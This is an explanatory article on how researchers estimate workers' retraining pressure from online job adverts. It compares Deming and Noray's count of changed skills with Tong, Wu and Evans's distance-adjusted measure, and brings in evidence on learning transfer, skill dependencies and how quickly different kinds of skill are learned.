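# Counting new skills and measuring skill distance: two ways to estimate how much retraining workers face

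## What is retraining pressure, and how can job adverts reveal it?

Retraining pressure is how much a worker must learn to keep meeting the changing requirements of an occupation. Researchers often estimate it from online job adverts. For example, comparing the skills listed in an occupation's adverts in 2010 and 2018 gives a first idea of what its workers have had to learn.

The difficulty is deciding how much each new skill should count. Tong, Wu and Evans (2025), in *Lower-skilled occupations face greater upskilling pressure in U.S. job ads*, illustrate this with two jobs. A computer programmer knows one programming language, and employers start asking for another. A food batchmaker makes large quantities of food for packaging and distribution, and employers start asking for database administration. A simple tally gives each of them one new skill, even though the programmer already understands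 how programming languages work and the batchmaker may never have used a database.

Two studies of the American labour market disagree mainly about how to treat such cases. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, added up changes in skill shares, a skill share being the fraction of an occupation's adverts in a given year that list a given skill. This count-based measure treats all skills as equally different from one another. They found the most change in technology-intensive occupations such as computing and engineering. Tong and colleagues used a distance-adjusted measure, in which a new skill counts for more the further it lies from the old ones. They found the most change in lower-skilled occupations, whether "lower-skilled" meant fewer listed skills, lower pay or lower education requirements. The programmer's job changed almost three times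 as much as the batchmaker's by the count-based measure, but about a fifth as much by the distance-adjusted one.

Deming and Noray wanted to explain why the earnings advantage of computer science and engineering graduates shrinks with age, not to measure retraining costs. Their model assumes that workers learn every new task from scratch, a simplification that Tong and colleagues object to.

### From advert to data

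Before researchers had large collections of job adverts, they relied mostly on surveys and fixed lists of what each occupation involves. The standard American source is O\*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations. In *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) report that O\*NET has an average of 71 observations per occupation, from a single point in time, and that it was not designed to track change over time. Adverts are dated and number in the millions, so researchers can use them to compare the same occupation at different times.

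Both sides of the dispute use adverts from one company, Lightcast, which was called Burning Glass Technologies when Deming and Noray wrote. Deming and Noray compared adverts from 2007 with adverts from 2019, about 22.7 million in total. Tong and colleagues used 167 million adverts from 2010 to 2018 and kept the 721 occupations that had at least 100 adverts every year.

Programs known as spiders first visit job boards and company websites and copy the adverts they find. Deming and Noray describe more than 40,000 such sites; Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* now gives a figure of over 220,000, including past sources. Carnevale, Jayasundera and Repnikov (2014), in *Understanding Online Job Ads Data*, warn that a spider that collects adverts every two weeks will produce an artificial spike in the data every two weeks.

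Employers post the same advert in many places, so Lightcast removes duplicates. Its spiders skip adverts they have already copied from a site. The company then compares job title, employer and location across sites and treats any match within 60 days as the same posting. This removes up to 80% of what the spiders collect. Lightcast would still count a job six times if the employer advertised it every day for a year on different sites.

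The number of duplicates left in the data depends on how a duplicate is defined. In *Review of Burning Glass Job-ad Data*, Lancaster, Mahoney-Nair and Ratcliff (2019) checked 63,610 Virginia adverts from July 2017. They found 18,431 apparent duplicates (29%) when they compared 13 fields, but none when they compared all 52. Some of the adverts that matched on 13 fields may well be for separate openings at the same employer. Meisenbacher and colleagues repeat the 29% without saying that it depends on which fields are compared.

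Software then tags each advert by matching its words and phrases to a long list of named skills, including abbreviations and older names. It uses the surrounding text to settle ambiguities, such as whether "AWS" means Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. Deming and Noray's adverts had nine tags on average, drawn from 15,003 distinct skills that ranged from "detail-oriented" to phlebotomy and JavaScript. Lightcast now extracts about 13 tags per advert, and its list contains 34,000 skills, according to Lightcast's *Our Data*. The list's level of detail strongly affects any count of skills. Python and R each have their own tag, so an occupation whose workers use many named software products can gain and lose tags quickly even where the underlying work has changed little.

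Finally, each advert gets an occupation code from the government's Standard Occupational Classification, whose six-digit codes identify detailed occupations. Lightcast assigns codes using hand-written rules, and uses a machine-learning model only where no rule fits. Lancaster and colleagues cite an example of miscoding from Morgan and colleagues (2017), who found that 23% of adverts coded as physician assistant jobs were for something else, often because "PA" stood for Pennsylvania. Burning Glass corrected that error in both old and new data.

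Outsiders cannot inspect the company's tagging software, but Meisenbacher and colleagues have published an open toolkit that does similar work. In their example, a barista's advert, the toolkit finds the right occupation code, the hourly wage of $20, and sensible skills such as preparing food and drinks. It also lists the task of determining packaging requirements, which the advert does not mention. Across millions of adverts, many such errors will cancel out if they are equally common in both years. Workshift's *Job Postings Aren't Jobs* reports that four public tools that assign six-digit codes from job titles alone are right only 30% to 49% of the time. Those figures do not apply to Lightcast, which does not publish its error rates, but they suggest how hard the task is.

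Every month, Lightcast re-tags its entire archive of job adverts with its latest software, which helps researchers study change. When it added a tag for generative AI agents in January 2025, it could search for the skill in all its earlier adverts too. Without re-tagging, a skill might look new only because Lightcast had just added a tag for it. However, two research teams that obtain data on the same adverts a few years apart may receive somewhat different tags.

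### Which jobs the adverts miss

Not every job opening appears online, and openings that require less than a bachelor's degree are more likely to be missing. Carnevale and colleagues estimated from 2013 data that employers posted 60% to 70% of openings online. The share was 80% to 90% for jobs that required at least a bachelor's degree, 30% to 40% for those that asked for some college or an associate's degree, and 40% to 60% for those that required a high-school diploma. Burning Glass later put the overall share at about 85%.

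The number of online job adverts can closely match official totals even when some occupations are badly misrepresented. Lightcast reports that its monthly count of adverts has averaged 99.1% of the official count of job openings since 2013, but says that construction and food preparation may be under-represented. According to Lancaster and colleagues, Hershbein and Kahn (2018) compared adverts with official employment surveys and found that computer and mathematical occupations were over-represented by a factor of more than four, while production, transport, construction and food preparation were under-represented. An OECD working paper, *How well do online job postings match national sources*, compared Lightcast's data with official vacancy figures in four English-speaking countries and found that the data represent regions considerably better than occupations.

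More recent figures from a different collection of adverts show a similar imbalance. According to LMI on the Web's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity*, construction and extraction made up 2% of expired adverts in the National Labor Exchange in 2025 but 6% of workers' job changes. Computer and mathematical occupations made up 7% of adverts and 4% of job changes. For most of the 22 broad occupational groups, the two shares differed by less than two percentage points.

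So the adverts over-represent the programmer's group and under-represent production workers such as the batchmaker. This is a limited problem, because each skill share is calculated within one occupation. If half of all batchmaker openings are never advertised online, the skill shares will still be right as long as the other half require the same skills. That is a large assumption, since online adverts come disproportionately from big employers.

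Having few adverts to compare causes a separate problem. Suppose the share of employers who want a certain skill is 10% in both years. Two samples of 100 adverts will still differ by about three percentage points on average, by chance. Two samples of 100,000 will differ by about a tenth of a point. A measure that adds up absolute differences over many skills adds up this noise too, and chance can also alter which skills come out as an occupation's most requested. Such measures therefore tend to exaggerate change in the occupations with the fewest adverts. This could exaggerate the finding of Tong and colleagues, to the extent that their lower-skilled occupations also have few adverts, but it cannot explain why Deming and Noray found so little change in such jobs.

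Coverage may also change over time. About 80% of Deming and Noray's adverts come from 2019, partly because far more employers were posting online by then. If the employers who began posting later had always wanted different skills, adding their adverts would make it look as though the occupation's skill requirements had changed. Hershbein and Kahn found only small shifts in the occupational mix between 2007 and 2015, which suggests that the balance between occupations was fairly stable, but the mix of employers within each occupation could still have changed.

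Burning Glass has no data for 2008 and 2009, so Deming and Noray start just before the financial crisis and Tong and colleagues start just after it. Employers tend to ask for more in a slump, when applicants are plentiful. But the different years do not explain why the studies disagree about the two example jobs, because when Tong and colleagues applied Deming and Noray's method to their own adverts, the programmer still scored well above the other job.

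### What a change in the adverts can mean

Retraining pressure concerns change within an occupation. A batchmaker who leaves the factory to become a programmer has a lot to learn, but has changed occupations, and the requirements of batchmaking need not have changed. Much of the earlier research looked at shifts between occupations, such as how cheap computing reduced the number of routine jobs. Adverts let researchers study how the requirements of a single occupation change over time. They can't do this perfectly, because even a six-digit occupation code covers a range of jobs. If factories that use databases hire a growing share of batchmakers, the average advert will change even if no factory has changed its requirements.

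Adverts also describe what employers request, which may differ from what workers do or can do. An advert may leave out skills that everyone in the trade takes for granted, or include some that the job hardly uses. Some firms advertise to collect CVs when they have no post to fill. Others hire without advertising. Workshift cites work by Steven Davis and colleagues in which establishments with no vacancies at the end of a month made more than 40% of the following month's hires.

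Job adverts can miss new skills in licensed professions. Deming and Noray observe that if medical schools change what they teach, hospitals do not need to list the new skills, because they know that recent graduates have them. Doctors may then have to learn a lot that never appears in an advert.

A tag records only that an advert mentions a skill. The skill files that Lancaster and colleagues describe give the skill's name, its broader family, and whether it is general or specialised, but not how well the worker must master it. "Database administration" in a batchmaker's advert might mean full responsibility for a database, which could take months to learn, or keeping production records in one, which could take an afternoon. The adverts also do not show what people already in the job know. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their data capture employers' demand and hiring expectations, and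 that the learning a change requires will depend on the worker's aptitude and preparation.

Entering an occupation also takes a different kind of effort from keeping up with it. Becoming a programmer from scratch takes years, and measures such as the education requirement or the number of skills listed reflect that effort, which Tong and colleagues call first-order. They measure the second-order effort, which is how far the requirements have moved for someone who already met them. An occupation can be hard to enter and easy to keep up with, or the reverse. Programmers can therefore train for longer than batchmakers even if, as Tong and colleagues claim, lower-skilled occupations face more upskilling, because the claim is that the batchmaker's requirements have moved further from where they started.

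### Two meanings of "overstates"

Critics of count-based measures say that counting new skills overstates how much retraining technical workers face. They may mean that it ranks the wrong occupations first or that its total is too high, and either can be true without the other.

Suppose someone converts a count of new skills into hours by allowing 40 hours for each skill. If each skill takes only 20 hours in every occupation, because half of it is already familiar, the estimated total is twice what it should be, but the ranking of occupations is correct. Now suppose a programmer needs 10 hours to learn a new skill and a batchmaker needs 70. If each has one new skill to learn, the estimated total of 80 hours is correct, but the two workers have the same count even though the batchmaker faces seven times as much learning.

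Any score that rises whenever the amount of learning rises can be used to check a ranking. Checking a total requires a common unit, such as training time, because a sum of skill shares and a distance between sets of skills are not amounts of the same thing. *Low-Skilled Occupations Face the Highest Upskilling Pressure* (Tong, Wu and Evans, 2021), an earlier version of the distance study, attempted a conversion and estimated 51 days of schooling for the batchmaker and 11 for the programmer. Without such a conversion for both counts and distances, a reversed ranking is evidence about who faces the most retraining but does not show how much retraining there is.

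## Which occupations change most when new skills are simply counted?

Computing, engineering and technical sales jobs change most, while driving, cooking and cleaning jobs change least. Deming and Noray found this by comparing job adverts from 2007 and 2019. Lightcast's index, which starts from the same simple sum, gives a similar ranking for more recent years.

### Adding up the changes

Deming and Noray take one occupation at a time. They list every skill that appears in its adverts in either year and work out its skill share in each. A skill that appears in only one year has a share of zero in the other. They then take the difference between the two shares, ignore whether it is a rise or a fall, and add up the differences:

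skill change = sum over all skills of |share in 2019 − share in 2007|

Suppose an imaginary programming job has 100 adverts in each year, which mention only four skills between them.

| Skill | Share in 2007 | Share in 2019 | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| JavaScript | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Adobe Flash | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Python | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

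The total is 0.80. Adverts can also get longer, which raises many skill shares at once even if the work stays the same. To correct for this, Deming and Noray multiply each occupation's total by the ratio of skills listed in 2007 to skills listed in 2019. Here the average advert lists 1.4 skills in 2007 and 1.6 in 2019, so the corrected score is 0.80 × 1.4 / 1.6 = 0.70.

The correction reduces the effect of longer adverts but does not remove it. Suppose every skill share in an occupation rises by half, so that the average advert goes from four skills to six while the mix stays the same. The uncorrected total is 2, and the correction lowers it to 1.33 rather than zero.

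Before the correction, a score of 1 could mean that one skill went from none of the adverts to all of them, or that ten skills each moved by ten percentage points. Falls count as much as rises, so Flash adds 0.30 to the example's score, even though workers don't have to learn anything to stop using it.

Counting falls makes sense because Deming and Noray wanted to study how quickly the skills that graduates learn at college go out of date. They gave each college subject an average score based on the occupations held by its graduates aged 23 to 26. Computer and information sciences scored 4.06, engineering 3.52, history 2.69, and education 1.84. They used these scores in their analysis of earnings over a career. They also said that workers in technology-intensive fields may have to acquire more new skills than other workers, but this refers to the number of skills, not how hard each one is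 to learn.

### The ranking

The average score, weighted by the number of adverts, is 3.01. The most and least changed of the detailed occupations with at least 10,000 adverts appear in Deming's *Online Appendix for "Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers"* (2020):

| Most changed | Score | Least changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web developers | 6.29 | Bus drivers | 1.03 |
| Sales engineers | 5.71 | Heavy truck drivers | 1.12 |
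| Other sales representatives for services | 5.42 | Lifeguards and ski patrol | 1.23 |
| Database administrators | 5.42 | Restaurant cooks | 1.24 |
| Computer network architects | 5.16 | Bakers | 1.30 |

Computer programmers scored 4.44. Food batchmakers are not in the list, but food processing workers, the wider group to which they belong, scored 1.72.

Highly educated workers do not always score higher. Surgeons scored 1.52, about the same as people who pack goods by hand (1.50), and secondary school teachers scored 1.48. Executive secretaries scored 4.09, almost the same as industrial engineers. Doctors' scores may be low partly because job adverts omit new skills in licensed professions. But veterinarians also need a licence, and they scored 4.58, slightly more than programmers. Deming and Noray's main results held when they left out education and healthcare.

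Deming and Noray also ran a simpler count that, unlike the formula, allows for changes in which firms advertise online. They called a skill new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and either did not exist in 2007 or had become 20 times as frequent since then. They then compared adverts that the same employer had posted for the same occupation in the same city, adjusting for the advert's length and the education and experience it required. About 29% of adverts in 2019 listed at least one new skill, with 47% doing so for computer and mathematical jobs and below 20% in education, law, and community and social services. Changes in which employers advertise online therefore do not fully explain the lead of technical occupations.

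Employers also look for new skills when they hire experienced workers. In computing and engineering, about 41% of adverts listed a new skill, both for entry-level jobs and for jobs that required 12 years' experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29% for entry-level jobs to 24% for jobs that required at least four years' experience. Experienced engineers may therefore face pressure to retrain, because a job they apply for in 2019 may require skills that no employer wanted when they started work.

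### Why technology-intensive jobs lead

Software is the main reason, with changes in requirements for specific programs accounting for about a third of the turnover Deming and Noray found in their simpler count. Python, R and the building-design program Revit were among the fastest-growing requirements, while Flash and the page-layout program QuarkXPress had become obsolete. Growth in software requirements closely matched growth in questions about the same software on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help. This is good evidence that the adverts reflect real changes in what programmers use.

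Other growing skills are clearly linked to technology but are not particular programs. The share of adverts that mentioned machine learning or artificial intelligence rose from 3.9% to 20.4% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) occupations. Digital marketing and social media skills grew quickly in business and management jobs. In healthcare, an important contributor was ICD-10, a medical billing classification that changed in 2015. A billing clerk who knew the previous version would have had much less to learn than someone new to medical billing, but a count of new skills doesn't reflect this difference.

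A skill can disappear without much harm to the workers who used it. Deming and Noray cite a study by Horton and colleagues (2019) of what happened after Apple announced that it would no longer support the program Flash. Demand for Flash skills collapsed, but programmers' wages did not suffer, because they quickly picked up other technical skills. A count of new skills would correctly record a large change in these programmers' jobs, but it would be a poor guide to how much the change harmed them.

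Occupations whose adverts list more skills can also score higher under the formula. Before the correction, the total cannot exceed the average number of skills per advert in the first year plus the average in the second. An occupation whose adverts average three skills in both years can score at most 6, while one whose adverts average 12 can reach 24. Some of the gap between web developers and bus drivers could come from how many skills their adverts list.

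Technical jobs have not always changed the most. Deming and Noray made a similar calculation for earlier decades, using adverts from three American newspapers. The rate of change in STEM occupations more than doubled between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, when personal computers arrived, and fell back in the 1990s. STEM occupations changed faster than others in the 1980s and again between 2007 and 2019, but not in the late 1970s or the 1990s. The ranking therefore depends on which technologies are spreading at the time.

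### Lightcast's Skill Disruption Index

Figures for how fast jobs are changing often come from Lightcast's Skill Disruption Index. *The Skill Disruption Index* (Hatton, Taska and colleagues, 2022) introduced it using job adverts from 2016 to 2021. The latest edition appears to be Lightcast's *The Speed of Skill Change* (2025). Its main finding is that 32% of the average job's skills changed between 2021 and 2024.

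Lightcast's index in *The Speed of Skill Change* starts with the absolute change in each skill's share of an occupation's adverts, as Deming and Noray's measure does. Lightcast then gives more weight to skills that command higher pay and to skills that many occupations require, adds up the weighted changes, and converts the totals to a scale from 0 to 100. The index covers 599 occupations and more than 32,000 skills. Computer scientists score highest, at 93.7, and computer programmers score 70.1, while dishwashers and cooks score about 7.

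The index does not account for how similar skills are to each other. High pay could partly reflect how hard a skill is to learn, since difficult skills tend to be scarce. But Lightcast describes a single pay premium for each skill, so Python would get the same weight whether the worker already writes JavaScript or has never programmed. Weighting by pay also raises technical occupations in the ranking. Hatton and colleagues give the example of Microsoft Office, which many jobs require but which is unlikely to raise a salary the way Python would.

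Lightcast's 32% is the average index score across all occupations, on a scale from 0 to 100. It would be the percentage of skills that changed only if a score of 100 meant that every skill had changed. Lightcast does not say that 100 means this, and the weighting for pay makes it unlikely.

Lightcast's other headline figures have similar problems. It says that 75% of skills changed in the quarter of jobs that changed most. But only 15 of the 599 occupations score above 75, so 75% cannot be the average for that quarter, and the method section gives no other calculation that would produce it. Lightcast also argues that change is speeding up, because the figure for the five years from 2016 to 2021 was 37%, not much more than the latest three-year figure. But Hatton and colleagues had described that 37% as the share of the average job's top 20 skills that had changed, which is a different measure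 from an average index score.

Any error in the tags becomes an error in such an index. According to Lightcast, the share of adverts for case workers that asked for a "green" skill rose from under 0.5% in 2021 to 53% in 2024. The software was probably matching some phrase that had become common in these adverts. It seems less likely that half of all case workers came to need knowledge of clean energy in three years.

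The ranking is still useful because converting the totals to a new scale does not change the order of the occupations. The index is therefore better evidence of which jobs changed most than of how much they changed.

### The World Economic Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026) reports that employers expect 40% of workers' core skills to change within five years. Core skills are those that employers consider essential to the work. This estimate comes from employers rather than job adverts. It was 35% in the first edition, in 2016, 44% in 2023 and 39% in *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025).

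More than 1,500 employers took part in the new survey. They tend to be large, judging by the method published with the 2025 edition. For that edition, the Forum surveyed 1,043 companies and directed its questions to chief executives and heads of personnel, learning or strategy. It aimed for companies with at least 500 staff and left out small firms.

Each employer estimates a percentage, and the Forum averages the estimates, according to a note to its chart *Disruption to skills 2025-2030, by economy* (2025). The result is a forecast, not a count of individual skills. In its method for the 2025 edition, the Forum describes adjusting for workforce size only when it forecasts numbers of jobs, so a company with 600 employees probably has as much influence on the skills figure as one with 60,000.

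Similarity between skills affects the answers only if the people answering happen to think about it. If accountants at two companies moved from one spreadsheet program to another, one personnel director might report a change in skills and the other might not.

The Forum breaks the figure down by country and industry but not by occupation, so we can't tell from it whether programmers or batchmakers face more change. Employers in lower- and middle-income countries tend to expect more disruption than those in rich ones.

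The Forum does use similarity elsewhere in the new edition, to examine how workers could move from shrinking occupations to growing ones. Of the occupations that most closely resemble a shrinking one, 44% are likely to shrink too. The Forum also counts skills to compare what workers need to enter growing and declining jobs, rather than what they need to keep up with a job they already have. The typical growing job needs 13 important skills and the typical declining job eight, according to the Times of Oman's *Growing jobs demand broader skills as workplace transitions become harder* (2026).

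### Every new skill counts the same

Because Deming and Noray's formula treats all skills as equally different, the score does not depend on which new skill appears. If the adverts for the imaginary programming job had begun to ask for phlebotomy (drawing blood) instead of Python, with the same skill shares, the job would still score 0.70. Lightcast's weights change how much each skill contributes, but they do not depend on what the worker already knows. The Forum's percentage also leaves out degrees of difference, because it counts each skill as either changed or unchanged.

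The same assumption causes errors when two skill names mean almost the same thing. If employers stop writing "teamwork" and start writing "collaboration", a count of individual skills records one skill disappearing and another arriving. Deming and Noray sorted skills into broader categories for some of their analysis, partly to avoid mistaking a change of wording for a change in the work. But counting by category still treats two skills as identical if they share a category and completely different if they don't.

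Counts still have the advantage of being easy to calculate and check. A researcher needs only the skill shares for two years and simple arithmetic, not an estimate of how alike any two skills are. Anyone who doubts the score for web developers can list the skills whose shares changed most and see exactly how much each contributed, which also makes a faulty tag easy to find.

Reproducing a published score exactly can still be difficult. A company owns the adverts, and Lightcast's method section does not give the weights behind its index. Deming and Noray's correction is also slightly ambiguous. They describe it as a ratio of "total skills" in the two years, which could mean the average number per advert or the total across all adverts. Both readings give the same result in the example above because each year has 100 adverts, but they would differ greatly in the real data, where most adverts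 come from 2019. The basic sum is still simple enough for critics to use, as Tong, Wu and Evans did.

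## Is a new skill easier to learn when it resembles one a worker already has?

Usually it is, but how much easier depends on the kind of skill and on which of the two the worker learned first. Distance-adjusted measures assume that similar skills are easier to learn. If a JavaScript programmer took as long to learn Python as someone who had never programmed, there would be no reason to give Python less weight as a new skill in the programmer's job.

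### How earlier learning helps or gets in the way

Psychologists use the term "transfer" for the effect of earlier learning on later performance. Shrestha, Barik and Parnin (2018) explain in *It's Like Python But* that transfer is positive when learning in one context improves related performance in another, and negative when it makes that performance worse. A driver in an unfamiliar car already knows how to steer, which is positive transfer, but may turn on the wipers when trying to signal a turn, which is negative transfer.

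The classic explanation is the theory of shared elements, which the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901. They trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles and found that the improvement carried over only partly to other sizes and shapes. They concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two have elements in common. The theory contradicted the belief, held by many teachers at the time, that subjects such as Latin trained the mind in general.

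If the theory is right, an ideal measure of distance would list the facts, habits and methods that make up each skill and count how many the worker lacks. Job adverts show only which skills employers request together, and an employer may want two skills because the job requires both, even if they have little in common. For example, employers may want nurses who can draw blood and keep patient records, but practice at one does little to help with the other.

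Near transfer takes place between similar tasks, such as driving a car and driving a van, and far transfer between tasks with little in common, such as playing chess and doing school mathematics. Researchers have not agreed on a boundary between the two, but they have found far transfer much harder to demonstrate.

Beyond a certain distance from the skills a worker already has, new skills may stop getting harder to learn. If a food batchmaker's experience of mixing ingredients doesn't help at all with learning database administration, it can't help any less with a skill that is even more different, so the extra distance doesn't add to the effort of learning. A measure that keeps rising with distance could therefore exaggerate the differences in learning effort between unfamiliar skills.

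### Programmers learning another language

Programming is a good test of the premise because many programmers learn several languages during their careers. *Here We Go Again* (Shrestha, Botta and colleagues, 2020) describes two earlier experiments. In one, Wu and Anderson asked programmers who knew the languages Lisp, Pascal and Prolog to solve programming problems, and found that writing a solution in one language helped them in another. In the other, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck asked experienced Pascal or C programmers to write a program in Icon, a language new to them. Their choices were strongly influenced by what would have been appropriate in the languages they already knew.

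Shrestha and colleagues then looked for signs of negative transfer in programmers' questions on Stack Overflow. They chose 15 pairs of languages and randomly sampled 30 posts for each, replacing any post that made no explicit connection between the two languages. Two of the researchers compared each programmer's assumptions about the new language with the answer the programmer had accepted. In 276 of the 450 posts (61%), the programmer had wrongly assumed that something from a familiar language would also hold in the new one.

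Similar languages did not always produce fewer mistakes:

| Pair of languages | Posts with a wrong assumption, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Kotlin and Java | 24 |
| C# and Visual Basic | 22 |
| Scala and Java | 22 |
| Python and C++ | 15 |
| Java and C# | 14 |
| PHP and Java | 14 |

Kotlin and Java have a lot in common, yet programmers made more wrong assumptions with this pair of languages than with any of the other 14 pairs. Some knowledge of Java did carry over. One Java developer correctly guessed that Kotlin could work out a variable's type without the programmer stating it. But programmers can extend a Java class unless its author forbids it, and a Kotlin class only if its author allows it. A Java programmer who doesn't know this may write Kotlin code that fails.

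These figures do not show that Kotlin is harder for a Java programmer than C++ is for a Python programmer. People post questions when they are stuck, so the sample leaves out everyone whose old knowledge worked. With only 30 posts per pair, chance could move a result by more than 15 percentage points. The study also did not compare these programmers with beginners, and a Java programmer with several wrong ideas about Kotlin may still learn it far faster than someone who has never written a program.

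The number of mistakes is also a poor guide to how long they take to fix. Shrestha and colleagues' interviews with 16 professional programmers are more helpful. The programmers had between 5 and 31 years' experience, and all had started learning a new language within the previous six months. One had moved from R, which numbers the items in a list from one, to Python, which numbers them from zero. This programmer lost about five minutes each time the old habit caused a mistake. Another had moved from Python to the statistical language SAS and was still confused about its basic structure after a few weeks.

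The programmers struggled most with features that had no counterpart in the languages they knew. One who had used C# for years already understood loops and functions but had to learn from scratch how Rust manages memory. *The Usability of Advanced Type Systems* (2023) argues that experience can even make Rust harder to learn, because programmers have to abandon common ways of structuring their code.

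Other difficulties had little to do with the language itself. Programmers had to get used to new editing and debugging tools, find reliable documentation, and learn what things were called before they could search for them. One programmer who moved from C++ to TypeScript found that even the system for storing code was different.

A simple formula can allow for both kinds of cost:

cost of a new skill = fixed cost + (rate × distance)

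A count of new skills assumes that every skill takes the same time to learn, however different it is from what the worker already knows. A pure distance measure assumes that a skill almost identical to an old one takes almost no time. The interviews suggest that neither assumption is right. Suppose each new skill takes a fixed 10 hours, plus 100 hours per unit of distance. A programmer who has to learn three new skills, each at a distance of 0.1, needs 60 hours. A batchmaker with one new skill at a distance of 0.8 needs 90. The programmer therefore needs two-thirds as much time as the batchmaker, but a count would give the programmer three times the batchmaker's score, and distance alone would give the programmer less than half of it.

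Teaching also affects how hard a new skill is to learn. Shrestha and colleagues cite Bower and McIver, who continually compared Java with C++ when teaching Java to students who knew C++, and found that the students benefited. Shrestha, Barik and Parnin built a training tool on the same principle. It teaches R to Python programmers by showing code in both languages, pointing out what they can reuse and warning them about likely misunderstandings. But most of the professionals in the interviews had no formal training in their new language. Two workers facing the same skill distance may therefore need different amounts of time, depending on whether anyone shows them what carries over.

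### When one skill builds on another

Most measures of skill distance give the same distance between two skills in either direction, but how much a worker has to learn often depends on which skill they start with. Someone who knows calculus already knows algebra, but someone who knows algebra may still have to learn calculus.

Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues (2025), in *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*, tried to identify which skills build on others. They used O\*NET, which rates how much each occupation requires each of 120 skills, abilities and types of knowledge. An earlier version, *Nested Skills in Labor Ecosystems* (2023), illustrates the method with mathematics and programming. If programming builds on mathematics, most occupations that require programming should also require mathematics, but many that require mathematics should not require programming.

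They first turn the ratings into a yes or no for whether each occupation requires each skill. They then discard pairs of skills that appear together no more often than chance could explain. Suppose that, out of 800 occupations, 400 require mathematics, 100 require programming and 90 require both. Chance alone would give about 50 with both, so they keep the pair. For each remaining pair, they compare two proportions.

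- Of the occupations that require programming, 90 out of 100 (90%) also require mathematics.
- Of the occupations that require mathematics, 90 out of 400 (22.5%) also require programming.

Because the first proportion is much larger, the researchers infer that programming depends on mathematics.

If they are right, a symmetric distance leaves out a real difference in how much workers have to learn. A programmer whose employer starts asking for mathematics probably uses some already, while someone who uses mathematics but has never programmed has much more to learn when asked to program. The same may be true of programming languages. A C# programmer has to learn how to manage memory in Rust, but a Rust programmer who moves to C# can mostly leave that task to the language. The Stack Overflow study cannot test this because the researchers did not separate the posts by the direction of the move.

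The method has a serious weakness, however. Both proportions have the same numerator, here 90, so the one with the smaller denominator is always larger. The rarer skill therefore always appears to depend on the more common one. If nearly all programming jobs also required time management, the method could show programming as depending on time management, even though many people have learned to program while managing their time badly.

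A referee raised a related objection in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File*. The data come from job requirements, so they can show the order in which workers use skills but not the order in which they learn them. Hosseinioun and colleagues accept in the 2024 revision of their preprint that they did not observe learning directly.

They did find other evidence that careers follow the pattern when they analysed 70 million job moves in more than 20 million CVs, looking at the skills that each person's successive occupations required. Requirements rose over roughly the first five jobs, both for general skills and for the specialised skills that build on them. The trend disappeared when they shuffled the order of the jobs. General skills grew more than specialised ones in the first few jobs, and after that the two grew by similar amounts. Workers therefore seem to keep strengthening their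 general skills as they specialise, rather than finishing the basics first.

The study's evidence on language is more direct. If some skills depend on English, recent immigrants to the United States should lack those skills in particular. Among recently arrived Hispanic workers, the gap was especially large for specialised skills that depend on language. This could be because poor English makes those skills harder to learn, or because employers won't hire people with poor English for jobs that use them.

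Hosseinioun and colleagues call a specialised skill "nested" if it tends to build on general skills (programming, negotiation) and "un-nested" if it does not (repairing). They found that occupations with more nested skills require more education, but that this link becomes much weaker once they account for general skills. Much of the extra schooling may therefore go into learning general skills. If so, a worker who already has those skills would need much less time to learn a nested skill than one who doesn't, even if the nested skill is equally distant from both their jobs.

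It is less clear that un-nested skills have no prerequisites. Another referee pointed out that most of them are physical and suggested that they form a separate, shallower hierarchy. For example, choosing the right equipment could build on quality control, which could build on the ability to spot small differences quickly. Lee, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Unraveling Human Capital Complexity*, also used the 120 O\*NET skills and found that they fall into general, cognitive and physical groups. This fits the referee's suggestion but doesn't show whether physical skills build on one another. It is also uncertain whether some skills are nested. Food production, which is central to the batchmaker's job, counts as un-nested in the main analysis but nested in an alternative one.

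### Some kinds of skill take longer to learn

Two gaps of the same size may take different amounts of time to close if one is in manual skill and the other in reasoning. Lise and Postel-Vinay (2020), in *Multidimensional Skills, Sorting, and Human Capital Accumulation*, estimated how quickly workers adjust to what their jobs require. They combined O\*NET with a survey that has followed a group of young Americans since 1979. In their model, a worker's skills grow when the job uses them and fade when it doesn't:

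change in skill per month = speed × (level the job requires − worker's current level)

Workers therefore progress fastest at the start and slow down as the gap closes. Their speed differs between cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills, and can be expressed as a half-life, the time a worker takes to close half the gap. The table below gives the half-lives from the 2017 version of the paper, and its last column is calculated from them.

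| Kind of skill | Half-life when learning | Share of the gap left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1.7 years | 13% |
| Cognitive | 7.5 years | 63% |
| Interpersonal | 55.8 years | 94% |

By these estimates, a gap in cognitive skill takes more than four times as long to close as an equally large gap in manual skill. In the model, having cognitive skills one standard deviation below what the job requires eliminates the whole benefit of the match between worker and employer, while the same shortfall in manual skill reduces it by about 15%.

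The estimate for interpersonal skills is much less certain. Lise and Postel-Vinay describe these skills as essentially fixed over a working life, but the estimated speed is 0.001 per month with a standard error of 0.006. The data are therefore also consistent with interpersonal skills growing as fast as cognitive ones, at 0.008 per month. The difference in speed between manual and cognitive skills is large compared with its margin of error.

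Lise and Postel-Vinay inferred the speeds largely by comparing the jobs accepted by workers who had started with the same skills but had different work histories, without retesting their skills after a few years in a job. This makes it hard to tell whether a worker has learned something or has only shown an ability they already had. Aghion, Bergeaud and Blundell (2024), in *Social skills and the individual wage growth of less educated workers*, found that pay rises more with time in the job when the work relies on social skills. Their explanation is that neither the worker nor the employer can see these skills clearly at first. Lise and Postel-Vinay's model leaves out this discovery, so its estimates of learning could include it.

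The half-lives also describe broad abilities, so a half-life of 7.5 years for cognitive skill doesn't mean that a programmer needs 7.5 years to get halfway to knowing Python. According to Peeples's (2021) slides on the paper, Lise and Postel-Vinay estimated workers' initial skills partly from their education and their results in a military aptitude test.

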